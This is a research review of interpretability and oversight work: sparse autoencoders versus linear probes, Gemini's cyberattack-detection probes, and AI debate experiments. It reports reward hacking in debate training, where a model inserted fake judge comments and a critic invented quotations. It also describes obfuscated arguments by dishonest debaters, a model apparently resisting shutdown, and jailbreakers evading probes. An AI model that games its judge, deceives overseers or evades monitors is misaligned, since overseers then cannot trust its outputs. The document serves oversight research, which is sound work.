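The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' full reconstructions, with no limit on the number of features. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations when tested on new examples of the familiar kind, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar set. The reconstructions evidently lacked some information relevant to harmful intent.

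SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing clues like this from the data probably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison understates what the SAEs contributed. However, Smith and colleagues note that other researchers had found similar clues by looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe.

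The same post revisited the problem of very frequent features in JumpReLU SAEs. The researchers added a penalty that rises with the square of a feature's frequency, which removed most of these features. Reconstructions were slightly worse than with the usual penalty but still compared well with those of gated and TopK SAEs, so JumpReLU did not lose its lead, as had been feared it would.

### The decision and an objection to it

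The team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. It would still use SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour, but it no longer expected them to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had over-invested in them. The probing results alone would not have changed its direction, but other groups had also reported disappointing results on steering, removing knowledge from models and other kinds of probing, and the clear successes were few and mostly in niche settings.

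Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test SAEs. Marks argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than a linear probe. On this view, the result counts against a hypothesis about interpretable classifiers in general. A fairer test would let a person inspect the features and decide which ones the classifier may use.

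One of the researchers replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so performing worse than a linear probe counts against SAEs whatever the cause. The researcher also thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, or that harmful intent is not a single concept in the model.

Marks's objection holds for the probes that used only a few features, since their failure could have several causes. But it does not apply to the probes on full reconstructions, which had no such restriction and still did worse, so they are the stronger evidence that the SAEs themselves lose information.

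### AxBench

The steering results the team had in mind came from *AxBench*, a Stanford paper by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). For each site they tested, the researchers took 500 concepts from the automatic labels on Gemma Scope's features and had a language model write texts containing each concept. They then compared ways of detecting the concept and of making Gemma 2 write about it.

They scored detection in the same way as the harmful-intent test. For steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that fails completely on any of them scores zero. Averages over two layers in each of two models were as follows:

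| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It is close to what the reader of the April 2024 update suggested, and it beat SAE features at both detection and steering. The success of the anger feature did not generalise to this larger test. Choosing features with labelled texts greatly improved detection, but only to about the level of a classifier that counts words (0.914), and it did not improve steering. The linear probe was also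 among the best at detection but among the worst at steering.

Wu and colleagues warn that the automatic labels were part of the problem, because they tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. A feature might therefore do something useful that its label does not describe.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this point in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled Gemma Scope features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

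The comparison with LoRA favors the sparse autoencoders, because LoRA's score comes from the original AxBench concepts, and the new labels were probably easier. Prompting also improved with the new labels. The study still shows that bad labels caused much of the poor steering score, but Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as a kind of "controlled damage", more useful for research than for products.

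### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept most of these results in *Position*, the most developed defence of SAEs. They observe that in the disappointing tests, the researcher always names the concept in advance and uses a method to detect it, write about it or remove it. Labelled examples and prompts work well for those tasks. An SAE instead produces a long list of candidate concepts, which helps when the researcher does not know what to look for.

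Peng and colleagues' examples include finding which concepts predict whether people click on a headline, and which separate the speeches of the two parties in the US Congress. They suggest similar searches for unknown biases in AI systems and unknown predictors of health outcomes. SAE-like methods can also show what a model represents partway through a task, such as after it writes the first line of a poem.

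The question-mark feature fits their argument because nobody on the DeepMind team had thought to look for it. The dispute is over whether SAEs are better at discovery than cheaper methods. In the comments on the March 2025 post, one of its authors compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. The author wrote that such methods can suggest hypotheses, but that it was unclear whether SAEs beat alternatives that don't need expensive training or access to a model's internals.

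Marks sees a different use for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to unexpected discoveries and most of it to cases where developers know what is wrong with a model but have no data that isolates the problem. For instance, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. With SAE features, a person can remove the gender information without examples labelled for gender. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which made the demonstration less impressive than it first seemed. The argument still holds for problems that no word list can capture, but it needs a harder example.

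### The pragmatic turn

By late 2025, the DeepMind team was calling its new approach "pragmatic". Researchers start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and use whatever method works best. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that the team had moved most of its interpretability effort away from SAEs after mainly negative results on practical tasks. One new line of work is investigating why a model behaved suspiciously. In one case, a model that seemed to be protecting itself from shutdown was in fact responding to ambiguous instructions.

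The team continued some work on SAEs. It released Gemma Scope 2 so that outside researchers could study the newer Gemma 3 models. The collection contains SAEs and skip-transcoders, which are related networks that predict a layer's output from its input and include a direct linear path between the two.

However, Google adopted probes for its own products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every prompt with a second language model might double the cost of running the system. A probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed, and the best probes were about as accurate as those monitors.

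Production conditions were harder than the March 2025 test. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, where a harmful request may occupy only a few tokens and a probe that averages over the whole prompt dilutes the signal. The team's "MultiMax" probes instead have several parts, each of which takes its score from the single most suspicious token, and this improved accuracy on long prompts. Training directly on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much for similar results.

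The best results came from combining the two kinds of monitor. The system relies on the probe when the probe's score is very high or very low, and passes uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. The team also reports a combination that did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

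This work informed the probes that Google now runs in versions of Gemini available to users. Shah and Farquhar say that deploying the probes was complicated because they affect many parts of Google's infrastructure, and that the Frontier Safety Framework helped by prompting the company to start early. The new designs still do little to stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through. Kramár and colleagues cite research suggesting that preventing such attacks may be impossible.

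## Debate as a way to supervise stronger AI

Debate was the team's main candidate for amplified oversight. A judge too weak to find the right answer may still recognise it after two AIs have attacked each other's claims. Training rewards the AI that convinces the judge. If the truth is easier to defend than a lie, the AIs should learn to win by being honest.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a change to a program too large for a person to review, and a second AI looks for faults. The second AI claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge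 now only has to look up which version is installed.

### The original result and obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and analysed it using computational complexity theory. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They proved that with two optimal debaters, such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe this class is far larger than the class of problems the judge could solve alone.

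Debate greatly reduces how much a judge has to check, as board games illustrate. Working out who wins under perfect play can mean searching an enormous number of possible games. But if two perfect players play each other, the judge only has to watch one game to see who wins. In a debate, the players similarly follow one line of disagreement down to a claim the judge can check.

Real AI systems are not perfect players, and a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The honest debater knows the claim is false because a quick test shows that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a thousand ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor.

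Only one of those thousand claims is false. An optimal debater would factor the number and identify the false claim, but a real debater has no practical way to do that and can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge could also run the quick test in this case, but many questions have no such test. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had arisen unintentionally in experiments.

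In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater can win in polynomial time even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. It avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, instead of breaking claims down as they go. In the software example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

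The honest debater's work is polynomial in the length of the argument a human could judge, so it could take far too long. The team wanted the work to depend instead on the length of the argument an AI could judge, which may be much shorter. In its August 2024 summary, the team mentioned unfinished research that it hoped would achieve this.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol brings back the step-by-step breakdown, but the opponent no longer has to find the false step. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither player can find a flaw, Bob wins.

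Suppose Alice tries the argument about the thousand ranges. Bob knows that one claim is false but not which one, so he gives each a probability of 99.9%. If Alice cannot factor the number either, she cannot show that any of these probabilities is wrong. The argument fails because it needs all thousand claims to be true, and Bob's probabilities imply that about one is false.

The same argument would also fail for a number that is prime, because its conclusion depends on the tiny difference between 99.9% and 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on its conclusion. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable, and needs only about as much computing power as the prover. The protocol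 may therefore reject a true claim that has no stable argument, but this is safer than accepting a false one.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026.

A debate protocol that rewards honesty may still leave other problems unsolved. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debater can be honest and follow the rules but still include information in the transcript that it should not disclose.

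### The July 2024 experiment

Most earlier experiments used reading comprehension tasks in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. One of these, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants. Debate had no such advantage when AI took those roles (78%, against 80% for consultancy), partly because the models were bad at finding useful quotations.

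Future AI will probably also reason better than its judges, so Kenton and colleagues tested gaps in ability as well as in information. They used nine sets of questions, with two possible answers to each question, and sampled 128 questions from each set. The sets were of three kinds:

- **Extractive:** the debaters see an article that the judge cannot, and a tool confirms whether their quotations from it are genuine.
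- **Closed:** everyone sees the same question, on a subject such as mathematics, logic or science.
- **Multimodal:** everyone sees the same question and an accompanying image.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. Debates lasted three rounds. The consultant had to argue for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the rest.

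Debate gave more accurate judgements than consultancy on all the kinds of task. The researchers admit that consultancy is easy to beat, because half the time the judge hears only a case for the wrong answer. A harder test is whether a judge does better with a debate than by answering alone, without the article:

| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
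| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge that could read images, and debate made no significant difference to its performance on the multimodal task (p = 0.11). For closed tasks, the middle two rows are the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Outside researchers obtained similar results in *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, and also found some evidence that judges favour debaters similar to themselves.

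The team also tested having the strong model argue for the answer it would have given by itself. That answer was right on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed ones and 71% of multimodal ones. In this "open" form of consultancy, the judge was about equally likely to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge did slightly worse when the strong model was right but much better when it was wrong.

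Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, pointed out on the forum that weak judges would have scored higher if they had simply trusted the consultant. In response, the team checked its code and found that it had selected the debates using the weak judge's answers instead of the strong model's. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the strong model alone, and more accurate than in open debate.

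A judge who always trusts the stronger model is therefore hard to beat on average accuracy, but would reward every mistake the model makes. So for training, catching those mistakes matters more than average accuracy, and debate did better at this in the experiment.

### Poor judges and untrained debaters

Shah and colleagues nevertheless drew three discouraging conclusions in the August summary. Judges who read a debate about an article did significantly worse than judges who read the article itself, though in theory they should do nearly as well or even better. Without an information asymmetry, weak judges did no better with debates than without them. There was also only limited evidence that stronger debaters make judges much more accurate, which is necessary for debate to keep working as AI improves. Kenton and colleagues found this effect clearly on extractive tasks, but on closed tasks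 the debaters differed little in persuasiveness and the judges' accuracy also varied little.

The team's explanation was that the models were bad at judging, since the arguments themselves seemed good. They read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the judge's bad logic or inattention caused only three of the mistakes. The explanation therefore fits the logic puzzles much better than it fits TruthfulQA.

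Human judges may do better than weak models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AIs. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. A DeepMind researcher explained on the forum that the team used weak models as judges mainly because it made research faster, and expected to use people when aligning a model in practice.

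A more basic limit is that Kenton and colleagues prompted existing models to debate rather than training them, whereas the theory's guarantees apply to debaters that have learned to win. Developers had also trained these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. Judges did no better when debaters picked the most persuasive of four drafts, which was a warning sign for training because this selection is a simple substitute for learning to persuade. Judges also did no better with three rounds than with one, although debate is supposed to help by letting debaters rebut each other.

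Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train debaters, on the older kind of reading task, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Across all stages of training, the judge was 77% accurate with debate and 68% with consultancy. Accuracy was 75% when the judge read two opposing consultants who couldn't see each other's cases, which suggests that most of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides and very little from letting them respond to each other.

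### Can a judge rule on ideas it does not understand?

In a comment on the August summary, a reader objected that people often lose debates even when they are right, partly because a hunch that something is unlikely can be more accurate than any explicit argument, even if the person can't explain it. The reader concluded that an AI that must argue its case is weaker than one that can use everything it knows. Shah strongly agreed that this was a problem and said the theory researchers were working on it.

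The reader's other reason was that the judge may lack the necessary concepts. For example, you might have to debate, in front of your boss, an inventor who claims to have a box that produces electricity forever. You say that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs something in, the box produces a little electricity, and your boss is impressed. If you appeal to how other machines behave, the inventor points to the sun, which has never stopped shining.

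Shah answered that you could break your claim into smaller ones until you reached an experiment your boss could run. He said you could also cross-examine the inventor, who would admit in other contexts that such machines are impossible. The reader replied that no practical number of experiments proves the general rule without concepts such as energy and entropy, which the boss lacks.

Shah did not think the boss needed them. The case for conservation of energy might include the claims that scientists have tested it many times and that the tests overwhelmingly support it. The inventor has to dispute one of these claims, and the debate continues on that claim alone. The boss can decide who wins without understanding the other claims.

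The reader then asked what happens if nobody can explain even the word "energy" to the judge. Shah accepted that debate might fail in that case but did not expect this to happen with unlimited time to explain. Developers could also keep the gap small by using each generation of aligned AI to help supervise the next. The reader thought such gaps were already common between people. Shah replied that people's arguments involve far less time and explanation than debate theory allows.

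Breaking the claim down answers part of the objection, because a judge can then settle a dispute without following the whole argument. It does not show that every dispute ends in something the judge understands. For that, Shah relies on keeping the judge close to the debaters in ability. Obfuscated arguments would also remain a problem, since the honest side has to know which claim to dispute.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

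Two studies from 2026 tested debate between stronger models, with judges that were not much weaker than the debaters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer, another copy assessed it independently, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the study's version of consultancy, the model that proposed the answer also defended it, without a critic.

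They scored the judges using macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. They also recorded how often judges who reached the right verdict in a debate had checked the claims for themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% |
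| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program treated some impossible totals as possible. Without a critic, the judge traced through the supplied examples and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the total for a three-node tree must be at least 5, so 3 is impossible. The judge confirmed this and rejected the program.

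In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, approved the answer after writing a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not have. Gemini 1.5 Pro had failed in a similar way in 2024, when it lost track of flaws that the honest debater had found. The results therefore support DeepMind's explanation and suggest that better models can overcome the problem.

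Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. They also found that nearly all of the effect came from the critic's opening message. Removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the pairings where debate helped.

### Training with debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the training experiment that the 2024 paper left for future work. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on rewards from an AI judge. After enough training, the model tends to find and exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

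The DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. In the debate version, the trained model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution within a word limit. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

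Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of Alice's solutions contained fake comments from the judge or Bob. Alice's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, and the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice did not develop these tricks, but still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

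Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with Bob. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small. Accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate, which is more useful because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

Rebuttals were also more useful here than in the earlier experiments, but only with a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited it to fewer than 50 words, it stayed more reliable if Alice could reply to Bob. A reply made no difference with the normal judge. The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently.

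Bob was less impressive. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote so much that the judge sided with Bob on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Against the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. The researchers think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues found that solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

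The judge is still part of the difficulty. Bob learned to classify solutions well when the team rewarded correct classifications, but progress was slow when the team instead rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

Mathematics was also an awkward test of the theory because the judge ruled only on the final answer. A solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer, so a judge who accepts Bob's criticism may still have to solve the problem. Elasky and colleagues had the same problem in pilot debates, where models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. They plan to use mathematics problems with a marking scheme for individual steps, which would give the critic something specific to dispute.
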